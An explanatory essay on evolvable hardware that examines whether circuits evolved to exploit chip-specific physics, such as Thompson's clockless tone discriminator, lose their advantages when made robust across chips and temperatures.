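# Does making evolved hardware robust sacrifice the gains from exploiting physics?

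## Evolved circuits, programmable chips and the rules designers follow

Evolvable hardware is a branch of engineering that designs electronic circuits with evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that copy biological variation and selection. The field dates from the early 1990s. Its best-known results came from the University of Sussex, where Adrian Thompson and colleagues evolved circuits without imposing the rules human designers follow. Some of these circuits were very small. One distinguishes two audio frequencies using a few dozen logic cells and no clock.

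A circuit that uses all the physical effects in its chip, including stray electrical ones, may be smaller or faster than a conventional circuit. But it may work only on that chip, or only at the temperature of the room where it evolved. Anyone who wants the same circuit to work on a thousand chips has to give up designs that depend on one chip's quirks. The loss could be large if those quirks produced the gain, or small if most of the gain came from physics that every chip of the type shares. It is also unclear whether a saving that disappears on the next chip should count as a saving.

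### How an evolutionary algorithm designs a circuit

Most work in the field uses a genetic algorithm, which Gordon and Bentley describe in *On Evolvable Hardware*. A string of bits, the genotype, specifies each candidate circuit, the phenotype. The algorithm starts with a population of strings, usually random ones. It tests each circuit and assigns a score, the fitness, based only on what the circuit does, regardless of how it works. It then picks parents, favouring high scorers. Recombination joins part of one parent's string to part of another's, mutation flips a few bits at random, and the cycle starts again with the offspring.

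Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, tried to evolve a simulated network of 100 logic gates that would oscillate at 1 kHz, although each gate responded far faster, within one to five nanoseconds. The genotype used 24 bits for each gate: three for its logic function, sixteen for the sources of its two inputs, and five that did nothing. A circuit scored higher the closer its output came, on average, to staying high for half a millisecond and then low for half a millisecond. From each generation of 30, the algorithm discarded the worst five circuits, copied the best one unchanged into the next generation, and bred the rest from the remaining 25, choosing parents by rank.

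The best circuit in the first random population oscillated at about 18 MHz. After 40 generations, the best ran at about 4 kHz, which was some 4,500 times slower but still too fast. Fitness was still rising when the researchers stopped the run. The circuit worked by beating, in which trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies drift in and out of step and coincide much less often than either train pulses. When the researchers gave the gates new random delays, the circuit did no better than a random one.

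That result is unsurprising, because the delays stayed fixed throughout the run and the fitness score did not penalise circuits for relying on them. Thompson and colleagues concluded more generally that exploiting the hardware's physical properties "must be traded against sensitivity to variations in them", but they did not quantify the trade-off.

### Programmable chips and where the testing happens

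Evolution on real hardware needs a chip that can become a different circuit every few seconds. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) can do this. It has a grid of logic cells and a network of wires, and bits in an on-chip memory determine what each cell computes and which wires join which cells. A typical cell contains a look-up table and a flip-flop, which is a one-bit memory that takes in a new value when a clock ticks. The textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018) explains the table with a two-input case, which needs four configuration bits, one for each combination of inputs. The cell computes AND if those bits are 0, 0, 0, 1 and OR if they are 0, 1, 1, 1. A table with *n* inputs needs 2ⁿ bits.

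A programmable chip's full set of configuration bits can serve directly as a genotype. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used the Xilinx XC6216, an array of 64 by 64 simple cells, each linked to its four neighbours. Eighteen bits per cell covered the features he needed. Every internal connection runs one way, so no setting could damage the chip and the algorithm could try any bit string. Xilinx later withdrew this series, and manufacturers stopped publishing what their configuration bits meant, which halted such experiments for nearly two decades. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed them on a cheap modern FPGA whose configuration format outsiders had decoded. Each of its logic blocks takes 864 bits, and the researchers had to restrict the wiring and the logic functions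 to keep the search manageable.

Testing candidate circuits in a simulator is called extrinsic evolution, and testing each one on a physical chip is called intrinsic evolution. Layzell (1998) compared the two in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*. A simulated circuit is easy to analyse because the user can view the signal at any point, but simulating even part of the physics of semiconductors is slow, and commercial simulators assume that components are arranged conventionally. A real chip is usually faster to test and includes all the physics, but measuring equipment can't reach most of its interior.

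Simulation and a real chip expose a circuit to different effects during testing, which matters for robustness because selection can only favour what influences the score. The simulated oscillator could come to depend only on gate delays. A circuit on a real chip can also come to depend on stray capacitance, disturbances in the power lines, or heat. Unconstrained evolution allows circuits to use whatever effects are present, with no rules on structure or timing beyond those the hardware imposes.

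### Why a logic gate is an amplifier, and how designers hide it

A logic gate takes in zeros and ones and outputs a zero or a one. Physically, it is a small group of transistors with high gain, so when the input voltage is near the middle of its range, a small change in it causes a large change in the output. Outside that narrow band, the gate is saturated, meaning that its output stays at one of two limits, which are called zero and one. While a gate switches between them, its output passes through every voltage in between, and its behaviour depends on its temperature, its wiring and nearby components.

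Digital designers remove this dependence with design rules. According to Gordon and Bentley, the aim is for each gate to saturate and the transients to die away before any part of the circuit uses the gate's output.

The best-known rule is to use a common clock, which sends the same regular tick to every flip-flop. The gates may produce stray values between ticks, but these don't matter because the flip-flops record only the values present when a tick arrives. The only timing requirement is then that the slowest path finishes before the next tick. The rule prevents a circuit from using anything that happens between ticks, such as the beating in the evolved oscillator, and it makes fast paths wait for slow ones.

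Thompson and colleagues got some indication of how much hardware clocking can add when they evolved a controller to keep a small robot away from walls. By their account, a conventional design would use timers to measure the sonar echoes, a clocked controller, and further circuits to generate pulses for the motors. They let the algorithm choose which signals had to follow the clock. One evolved controller turned echoes directly into motor pulses using 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops, not counting the circuit that generates the clock. They did not build the conventional version, so they could not measure the saving.

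Designers also restrict feedback, meaning paths that lead from a gate's output back to its own input. They allow a loop only if it passes through a flip-flop, so that a signal goes round once per tick. The remaining gates then settle to values that depend only on their inputs, regardless of each gate's delay. Gordon and Bentley report that a group at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba banned feedback altogether in early evolution experiments, so that a circuit that worked in the group's simulator would work the same way on any chip of that model. The ban rules out free-running oscillators and any circuit that stores information in a circulating pulse.

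The remaining convention is modularity. Thompson describes conventional design as breaking a system into parts that someone can understand separately, restricting how the parts interact, and repeating the process at the next level up. An engineer can then test an adder once and use it anywhere. This approach excludes parts that do two jobs or affect their neighbours by some route other than the intended wires. Layzell gives the example of a loudspeaker crossover, which sends low notes to one speaker and high notes to another. Engineers build it as two independent filters. A version that John Koza's group evolved in simulation had many connections between the two halves, though as of 1998 nobody had built it.

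In return, the manufacturer can guarantee that a design which obeys the rules will work on every chip of that type within a stated range of conditions, called the operating envelope. Gordon and Bentley note that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. Conventional engineering therefore sacrificed some efficiency for robustness before anyone evolved a circuit.

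### Why two chips of one type differ

The time a signal takes to pass through a gate depends on how the factory made that gate and on the conditions around it. Khwaira, Lounis and colleagues (2026), in *Ring oscillator performance of the ATLAS inner tracker pixel readout chip*, use this approximation for the delay:

$$T_{pd} \approx \frac{(L/W)\,C_L}{\mu\,C_{ox}\,P_v\,(V_{dd}-V_{th})^{\sigma/2}}$$

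Here *L* and *W* are the length and width of the transistor's gate, *C*<sub>L</sub> is the capacitance the transistor has to charge, *C*<sub>ox</sub> is the capacitance of its insulating oxide layer, and μ is the mobility of the charge carriers, roughly how easily they move through the silicon. *V*<sub>dd</sub> is the supply voltage and *V*<sub>th</sub> is the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. *P*<sub>v</sub> and σ are constants that engineers fit to each technology.

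Manufacturing shifts several of these quantities. *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) lists threshold voltage, channel length and oxide thickness among the causes of variation in look-up tables, and metal thickness among the causes of variation in wires. Whitley and colleagues loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model, in the same room, and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%.

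Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Degradation of Propagation Delay on FPGAs at the European XFEL*, measured a much larger sample of 298 FPGAs of the same model and speed grade, each with 100 small oscillators, inside a particle accelerator near Hamburg. The oscillators' frequencies ranged from 270 to 400 MHz, with a mean of 313 MHz. That spread partly reflects position on the chip and about seven years of wear under radiation, as well as differences between chips. The used chips were typically 3 to 5% slower than seven spares from storage. A speed grade does little to narrow the range because it sets only a minimum speed.

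Raising the supply voltage increases the denominator and so shortens the delay. Warming has two opposing effects. It reduces mobility, which varies with absolute temperature raised to a power between about −1.2 and −2. This alone would lengthen delays by 6 to 10% for 15 °C of warming near room temperature. But warming also lowers the threshold voltage, which speeds the gate up. This probably explains why *A 26 ps RMS time-to-digital converter core for Spartan-6 FPGAs* (2013) records a drop in oscillator frequency of only about 1.3% over such a range. In recent chips the second effect can outweigh the first. *Chypothermia* (2026) notes that circuits with features below about 28 nanometres can slow down in the cold, whereas older ones speed up.

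A clocked circuit gives identical answers across all this variation, provided that its slowest path finishes between two clock ticks. Engineers ensure this with a safety margin of extra time, voltage or area for the worst chip in the worst conditions. Circuits without a clock have no such margin, but variation affects some more than others. Whitley and colleagues built a clockless oscillator by hand, and it ran on all four chips with a slightly different frequency on each. They also evolved an oscillator and copied it to three other chips. Two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency. On the chip where it evolved, heating to 62 °C raised the frequency by orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and after refrigeration the circuit produced nothing for several minutes.

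Three chips are a small sample, and the evolved oscillator was unsteady even on the chip where it evolved. The comparison is still useful because both circuits broke the design rules, but only the evolved one failed to work on other chips. The hand-made circuit relied on a shared effect, the delay present in every gate. The evolved circuit evidently relied on at least one device-specific effect, a physical property that differs between nominally identical chips.

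### Robustness, fault tolerance and what they cost

Robustness here means that a circuit keeps its performance across the operating envelope, where every part works but none has exactly its nominal value. Fault tolerance means that it keeps performing when a part breaks, for instance when a memory bit sticks at zero. Thompson and colleagues treat a fault as an extreme case of variation, and an evolutionary algorithm can train for both in the same way, by including variations and faults in the test. Conventional engineering provides for the two separately. A clocked chip with generous margins is robust, yet Layzell points out that the failure of one transistor will often bring the whole system down. The usual protection against such failures is redundancy, but spare copies don't help a design that is too slow when hot.

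Engineers can make circuits more robust by using more components, running them more slowly or using more power. Digital designs, for example, include extra parts, which take up area. A designer who wanted one clock rate to suit every oscillator in the accelerator would have to plan for 270 MHz, about 14% below the mean and a third below the fastest. Raising the supply voltage would recover some of that speed but increase power use, which in ordinary chips grows roughly with the square of the voltage.

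A robust circuit may also be less accurate than a specialised one under the single set of conditions for which the specialised circuit was optimised. Performance under those conditions is called nominal performance, and optimisation specialists call the loss of nominal performance in a robust design the "price of robustness".

Finally, Thompson and colleagues warn that requiring robustness can lengthen the search by increasing the number of trials, which take up most of the method's time. Whitley and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds to load each candidate, so a run of 100 generations with 50 circuits spent nearly five hours on loading. Testing every candidate on five chips in turn would raise the loading time to about a day. Testing on all five at once would bring it back to about five hours but would require four more chips.

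Designers can trade speed, power, components and search time against one another, which makes it easy to misjudge what robustness requires. If a batch of chips is slow, an engineer can lower the clock rate, raise the voltage, or add hardware that works in parallel. If researchers count only components, they may conclude that robustness required no sacrifice even though it used more power or added weeks of search.

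## The tone discriminator evolved without design rules

The best-known product of unconstrained evolution is a small circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Adrian Thompson evolved it on the XC6216 chip and described it in 1996. His measurements support weaker versions of the two claims people cite it for, that ignoring the design rules saves hardware and that the resulting circuits work nowhere else.

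### The task and the search

Thompson gave the algorithm a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, or 100 of its 4,096 cells. Each cell could compute any logic function of two inputs, or act as a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals depending on a third. A cell could also carry a neighbour's signal straight across while computing something else. The genotype used 18 bits per cell, or 1,800 bits in total. Thompson fixed the positions of one input and one output before the run and set the rest of the chip to constant values.

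The input was a square wave at one of the two frequencies. Ideally the output would go to a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. A circuit like this could decode data sent over a telephone line as two tones. Thompson wrote that the task would be trivial with a clock, or with an outside resistor and capacitor to time the wave. He allowed neither, and the algorithm couldn't use the flip-flops inside the cells. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 and 1 milliseconds, so a signal could pass through 20,000 cells in one cycle of the faster tone. Many people told Thompson that 100 cells could not tell the tones apart.

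The population was 50 circuits. As in the oscillator run, the algorithm kept the best circuit unchanged and chose parents by rank. On average, the top-ranked circuit had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The algorithm recombined parents 70% of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per offspring.

To test a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. Thompson then calculated the fitness as

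$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

Here *i*<sub>t</sub> is the integrator's reading for burst *t*, *S*<sub>1</sub> is the set of five 1 kHz bursts and *S*<sub>10</sub> is the set of five 10 kHz bursts. The score is the gap between the average output voltages under the two tones, regardless of which is higher. Thompson chose the constants *k*<sub>1</sub> = 1/30730.746 and *k*<sub>2</sub> = 1/30527.973 to correct for a small difference in how the integrator read the two square waves, so that a circuit that just copied its input would score zero. Without the correction, such circuits scored slightly above zero, and the search never progressed beyond them.

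An earlier version of the test recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, and runs that used it failed. Measuring the average voltage instead lets even tiny improvements raise the score. The score doesn't depend on how few cells a circuit uses, or on whether it works on another chip or at another temperature.

Thompson watched the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope as the run went on:

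| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | mostly high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steady 5 V | not steady |
| 1,400 | mostly high, irregular | mostly low, irregular |
| 2,800 | steady low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady low | steady high, with rare spikes |
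| 4,100 | steady low | steady high |

Evolution reached the final circuit indirectly. By generation 1,400 the population had lost its neat response to the 1 kHz tone, and by 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, which did not affect the score because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. At generation 220 the output also carried a ripple faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, so the cells were evidently working as amplifiers, in a voltage range that digital designers avoid.

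Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, saw no further change, and took that generation's best circuit as the result. Each trial took about five seconds, so 250,000 trials would have taken a little over two weeks, consistent with the two to three weeks he reported.

### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

Thompson next worked out which of the 100 cells mattered. He traced every path that led to the output, which eliminated about half of them. A program then picked cells at random, clamped each one's function to a constant 0 or 1, and kept the clamp if the score did not fall. A few cells in the top left corner each had too little influence for the test to detect, although clamping all of them together did noticeable harm. Thompson settled those cases by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He could clamp 68 cells at once, which left 32 that the circuit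 needed.

Some of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Clamping one of these in the top left corner produced stray pulses, or a short delay before the output responded to a change of tone. Clamping another, near the bottom right, badly degraded the circuit. No other cell used the result this cell computed, but two working signals passed through it on their way to other cells.

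Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might have affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another nearby. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, gives electromagnetic coupling as the established explanation, as do many later accounts.

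Popular accounts also get the count wrong. Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicon* (1997) describes 32 essential cells and "a further five" with no route to the output, and Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) adds them up to 37. But Thompson clamped 68 of the 100 cells, and the 32 that remained already include the unconnected ones. *On the Origin of Circuits* also says the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of the five, but he found that only one of them caused severe damage when disabled.

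The fitness formula did not reward circuits for using few cells. Thompson explained the small number differently: under common conditions, genetic algorithms like his tend to produce circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and a circuit that depends on fewer cells has fewer places where a mutation can do damage.

### How the circuit times a pulse

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell published a detailed analysis of the circuit. They first drew it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate, and the resulting diagram had three parts. Parts A and B contain feedback loops of the kind the design rules forbid. Part C is a multiplexer whose output feeds back into it after about 9 nanoseconds, so it can hold a 0 or a 1. The circuit's output comes from Part C.

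In many of the gates, such as AND and OR gates, one input can fix the output regardless of the other. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0. When the incoming wave goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in Parts A and B. All the gates in both parts settle within 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the wave goes low again.

Thompson and Layzell then fed the circuit single pulses. A short pulse sends the output high and a long one sends it low, in each case within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the gaps between pulses doesn't matter if each is at least 200 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore measures how long its input stays high, which is about 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone.

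This is hard to explain, because nothing seems to happen in the circuit while the pulse lasts. Parts A and B have settled, and Part C is holding a constant value. Thompson and Layzell found this so unlikely that they checked it in several ways. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse, which suggests that no cells were switching. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time, including at least one from every loop, and saw no activity while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. Finally, they built a detector from two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to show up at the pin, and it caught none.

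Thompson and Layzell simulated the circuit with many different gate delays and stray capacitances, but no simulated version could distinguish the tones. They also built it from separate multiplexer chips with similar relative delays, and that version failed too.

A better clue came from the run's history. Thompson and Layzell examined the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details that should not matter, such as where a cell took an input that it did not use.

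Similar oscillations appear inside Part A of the final circuit. When the pulse ends and the loops reconnect, Part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways. The difference appears in the first 100 nanoseconds, and Parts B and C turn it into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced this half of the process in simulation. It depends on precise delays in the connections out of Part A, and the unconnected cells all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the unconnected cells on the chip. This explains what the cells do for the circuit, but not how they physically do it.

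The other half remained unexplained. Something in the chip changes slowly during the pulse and determines how Part A starts up. Thompson and Layzell ruled out signals circulating in the loops, gates stuck between 0 and 1, and the chip warming itself. They guessed that an unidentified stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges.

The analysis did remove one worry about reliability. A circuit with free-running feedback can work for a long time and then change its behaviour without any outside cause, which a five-second test would not reveal. The tone discriminator returns to the same fixed state every time its input goes high, so Thompson and Layzell considered such a change very unlikely.

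### Other temperatures and other silicon

The chip's case was at about 31 °C during the run, varying by about 5 °C either way, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 31.2 °C it gave a steady high output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady low output for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around both test tones. Between those two frequencies, the output flickered.

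Thompson then put a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip to heat it, and opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening to chill it. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts at 43.0 °C, and the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5 °C. He did not report where between these temperatures the errors began, so the working range is between 10 and 19.5 °C wide. By comparison, Davidson gives −20 to 80 °C as typical for a conventional microprocessor.

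The shift is too large to come from gate delays alone. Warming by 12 °C more than doubled the frequency above which the output was steadily high, from 4.5 kHz to over 10.4 kHz, the exact frequency of the faster test tone. Reduced carrier mobility would change a gate's delay by at most about 10% over 15 °C. Leakage currents in silicon rise much more steeply with temperature, so a stray capacitance draining through them would fit these figures, though the temperature curves aren't enough to confirm this.

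To test how much the circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness, but a close relative in the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there. After 100 more generations, or about seven hours at five seconds a trial, the population again contained a perfect circuit. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original corner, its best circuit also lost fitness, but another member worked perfectly.

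A 7% loss of fitness roughly corresponds to the output being at the wrong level 7% of the time during one of the tones. A device that averaged the output over half a second could still easily tell the tones apart, but a digital circuit that responded to every change of level would make frequent errors.

The 1996 paper includes no test on a second chip. In 1999 Thompson and Layzell reported that the circuit's performance was "degraded" on another chip of the same type, but gave no figure. Popular versions of the story go further. The journalist Taubes, in *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, writes that Thompson's circuits in general wouldn't work on another chip or after a temperature change of a few degrees. Damn Interesting's statement that the circuit "did not work reliably" on other chips is closer to the evidence. An evolved circuit can fail completely on another chip, as the oscillator evolved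 by Whitley and colleagues did on two of the three others they tried. But that was a different circuit on a different model of chip, and in 2021 the same researchers were still working on recreating the tone discriminator.

Taubes also reports that some of Thompson's circuits had come to rely on activity outside the chip, in the computer that ran the genetic algorithm. One failed during a public demonstration after Thompson made a small change to the program.

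The discriminator kept 93% of its fitness when it moved to a new region of the chip. If the slow timing effect had existed only in the original corner, the circuit should have lost nearly all its fitness, so the effect was present in the new region too. The fine adjustment of delays between the parts probably differed, but a few mutations could restore it. Every XC6216 may therefore have the timing effect in usable form, even though simulators and circuits built from separate chips lack it. This test could not settle the matter, because two regions of one chip are more alike than two chips. Thompson later evolved a version of the circuit on several chips at once.

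### How small a conventional circuit could be

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". Press accounts were more precise. Davidson writes that the circuit has fewer than one-tenth of the components a human would have used. Taubes reports Thompson's estimate that a human designer would need ten to a hundred times as many cells, unless the design could use a clock. That would mean 320 to 3,200 cells. None of these accounts describes a conventional circuit built under the same limits.

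The mention of a clock matters a great deal because a clock allows simple designs. Davidson describes the obvious one, which counts the ticks between peaks of the incoming wave and finds ten times as many for the slower tone. An even simpler circuit samples its input at each tick, say every 40 microseconds, and compares the sample with the previous one. The 10 kHz wave stays at one level for only 50 microseconds, so three samples in a row are never all equal, and often they alternate. The 1 kHz wave stays at one level for about twelve samples, so it gives long runs of equal samples and never alternates. The output goes high if two comparisons in a row find a change, goes low if two in a row find no change, and otherwise stays where it was.

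On the XC6216, this design needs six cells, plus any needed for wiring. Four use flip-flops to hold the latest sample, the previous sample, the previous comparison and the output, and the other two make comparisons. With a suitable clock, the conventional circuit would be about a fifth of the size of the evolved one.

The comparison isn't fair to the evolved circuit, which had no clock and no flip-flops. A designer working under the same limits would have to build both from ordinary cells. According to Davidson, Thompson estimated that a ring oscillator, a loop of cells whose circulating signal can serve as a clock, would need far more than 100 cells. This is true if the ring has to be slow enough by itself. At 5 nanoseconds per cell and two laps per cycle, a ring with a 40-microsecond period would need 4,000 cells.

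A designer could instead build a fast ring and divide its frequency. A ring of eight cells completes a cycle every 80 nanoseconds, and nine stages that each halve the frequency lengthen the cycle to 41 microseconds. Each stage is a flip-flop, which can be made from two multiplexers, since a multiplexer that receives its own output can store one bit, as in Part C of the evolved circuit. On that basis, the ring takes 8 cells, the nine halving stages take 18, and the sampling circuit takes 11, for a total of 37.

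This estimate is only on paper. Wiring between cells that aren't neighbours would use more cells, and a working version might need extra gates to avoid glitches. The evolved circuit's count may also leave out some wiring, since signals pass through cells that Thompson could otherwise clamp. But even at twice the estimated size, the conventional circuit would fit into the same 100 cells and be far smaller than the 320 at the bottom of Thompson's range. The evolved circuit may still be smaller, but the evidence for a tenfold saving is weak.

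A proper test would have a skilled designer build the best circuit they could in the same corner of the same chip, with no clock, flip-flops or outside parts. Both circuits would have to meet the same standards for stray pulses and speed of response, and researchers would count wiring cells the same way in each. They should also measure power, because a ring oscillator runs all the time, whereas the evolved circuit stops switching whenever its input is high.

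The two circuits would also have to work over the same range of conditions, where the conventional design has an advantage that cell counts don't measure. Its sampling interval could vary from about 30 to 45 microseconds without causing errors. A ring oscillator on the XC6216 that varied by about 6% from chip to chip, like the hand-made one of Whitley and colleagues, would stay well within that range. One configuration should therefore work on every chip and over a much wider range of temperatures than the evolved circuit.

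To match that, the evolved circuit would need a temperature controller and several more hours of evolution for each new region of silicon. Davidson points out that a circuit that needs a temperature controller is no longer cheap and low-power.

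## The case for free search, the case against it, and how to measure the cost of robustness

The tone discriminator supports both sides of an argument about how far evolution should be free to ignore the design rules. It worked without a clock, but it worked less well in a different place or at a different temperature. The argument is older than the circuit, and the answer depends on how much of the benefit would remain if the circuit had to work everywhere.

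### Designs that engineers never consider

Thompson and colleagues made the case for unconstrained evolution in 1995. Engineers need the clock and the limits on feedback because their design model treats transistors as ideal switches, and these rules keep that model valid. Evolution on a real chip uses no model, so it doesn't need the rules.

They were more cautious about modularity. People need modules because they can only think about one part at a time, a limit that genetic algorithms don't have. But modules might still help evolution if they stop a mutation in one part from disrupting the others, and those modules may look nothing like the ones an engineer would design.

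Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) divided the case for free search into three hypotheses in *Explorations in design space*. The first is that conventional methods work within small regions of the space of possible circuits. The second is that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest, where better designs may lie. The third is that, in practice, these algorithms can produce designs outside the conventional regions that are "in some sense better". Thompson and his colleagues judged the first two true and called the third "a good working one", and they thought useful unconventional circuits were close.

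The first hypothesis is hard to dispute, since any rule that forbids some circuits leaves them unexamined. The second needs only one working example, such as the tone discriminator. The third doesn't follow from the first two. The best design in a large space is at least as good as the best in any region inside it, but a search of the whole space has far more bad designs to get through. "Better" also has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the chips and temperatures.

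The 1995 robot controller provides a small direct test, because the algorithm had been free to choose which signals followed the clock. When Thompson and colleagues forced every signal to follow it, all three runs failed. When they forced every signal to ignore it, three runs each produced a recognisable wall-avoider, but a much worse one. A successful controller from the original runs used a mixture, with unclocked sonar inputs, clocked motor outputs and a clock that ticked only nine times a second. Evolution did better when it could choose which signals to clock. But three runs of each kind are very few, and the clocked circuits had the same tiny memory and none of the timers an engineer would have added. There may also be a working clocked controller of that size that evolution didn't find.

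Evolved circuits can improve on conventional designs without exploiting unusual physics. Gordon and Bentley describe how Miller and colleagues used simulation to evolve circuits that multiply two-bit and three-bit numbers and are much more compact than traditional designs. The circuits combined multiplexers and exclusive-OR gates in ways that the usual algebraic methods for simplifying logic were unlikely to reach. They had no feedback, so only their logic matters, and they should work on any chip with enough time between clock ticks. A compact circuit is therefore not by itself evidence that breaking the rules that make circuits portable helped, because evolution may have departed only from designers' habits.

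The Tsukuba group proposed evolving with larger building blocks, which shortens the genotype. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson replied that coarser blocks make fitness change more abruptly from one design to the next, until evolution does no better than random search. Thompson also relied on neutral networks, sets of genotypes with equal fitness that are linked by mutations. A population that has stopped improving can drift along such a network until a better design is one mutation away. In support of this, Vassilev and Miller found that evolving three-bit multipliers became less effective when they forbade neutral mutations.

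If unconstrained spaces contain more of these paths, design rules could slow the search as well as reduce performance. But Thompson only speculated that neutral networks are common in hardware, and practical experience is mixed. Whitley and colleagues had to restrict the wiring of their chip to make the search feasible.

### Circuits that depend on one chip or one laboratory

The objection to unconstrained evolution is that it produces circuits that meet none of a manufacturer's needs. A manufacturer has to be able to copy a circuit onto chips that don't exist yet, check each copy quickly, and have some reason to expect it to keep working.

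The comparison of oscillators by Whitley and colleagues is the clearest evidence. Their hand-made oscillator, a ring of all the logic blocks in the chip's central column, varied by only about 6% across four chips. Their evolved oscillator, meant to pulse at about 1 kHz, was silent on two of the three other chips. On the third it pulsed at about 30 kHz (±5 kHz), roughly thirty times too fast.

Even on the chip it evolved on, the oscillator was less accurate than its score suggested, evidently because the algorithm had tested it during a second when its error happened to be small. Fitness was one divided by the error in hertz, measured over one second, and the best circuit scored 1, meaning an error of 1 Hz. When Whitley and colleagues observed the output for longer, the error was sometimes as large as 100 Hz, which would have scored 0.01.

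Differences between chips also slow the search. The obvious way to speed up evolution is to divide the population among several FPGAs, but Whitley and colleagues couldn't do this with nominally identical chips because a circuit's score on one chip was a poor guide to its score on another.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe circuits that relied on things outside the hardware. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors, on a board full of programmable switches. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so to get evolution started, the fitness formula rewarded strong output even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs succeeded, producing output within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts.

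Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but scored well because their outputs stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds that a test lasted. These outputs, of 10 to 50 millivolts, were apparently amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The printed tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch, whose impedance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very weak signals. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close.

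The real oscillators weren't portable either. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. A simulation that included the stray capacitance they expected failed to oscillate. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground.

Some oscillators also stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after reloading, whether the iron was on or off, so they didn't need the iron itself. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading, so they probably depended on electric charge left behind by one particular sequence.

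Testing on more chips would not have exposed all of these problems. Five copies of the radio in the same laboratory could all have passed, because the computers would always have been there. To catch the problem, the experimenters would have needed to test in another room or use a score that demanded a strong and steady signal. An operating envelope therefore has to include the surroundings, which the experimenter has to think of in advance.

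Bird and Layzell accepted that such circuits don't always generalise well, and compared them to organisms specialised for habitats that hardly vary. They argued that constraining evolution would make the circuits easier to understand but would lose the advantages of unconventional design, including the ability to build new kinds of sensor. The algorithm had found a use for radio waves in the room, which nobody had specified and a simulator would not have included.

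Thompson and colleagues had also conceded in 1995 that some tolerance is essential, because temperatures drift, chips age and a commercial design must run on more than one device. They predicted that evolution could be made to produce tolerant circuits. Their critics could accept all of this, but not the further prediction that these circuits would still exploit the hardware much more than conventional design does.

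### Clockless circuits on recent chips

Researchers can now run such experiments much faster. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone discriminator, evolved on a modern Lattice chip configured to imitate Thompson's. The set-up allowed more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches, so testing every candidate on several chips would no longer add weeks to a run.

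In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024), Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues evolved a network of 100 look-up tables, with feedback and no clock, to recognise handwritten digits. They wired the tables together at random, kept that wiring fixed, and evolved only the tables' contents. They shrank each image to 32 bits to suit their inexpensive board. A network with random tables got about 31% of digits right when a trained classifier read its outputs. After 10,000 generations, which took several hours, accuracy was almost 60%, and the classifier added little. The network handled more than three million images a second.

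They also evolved a network that repeated a stream of bits three steps late, using only stray capacitance and delays as memory. Such a network doesn't produce exactly the same output when it is given the same input on a later run.

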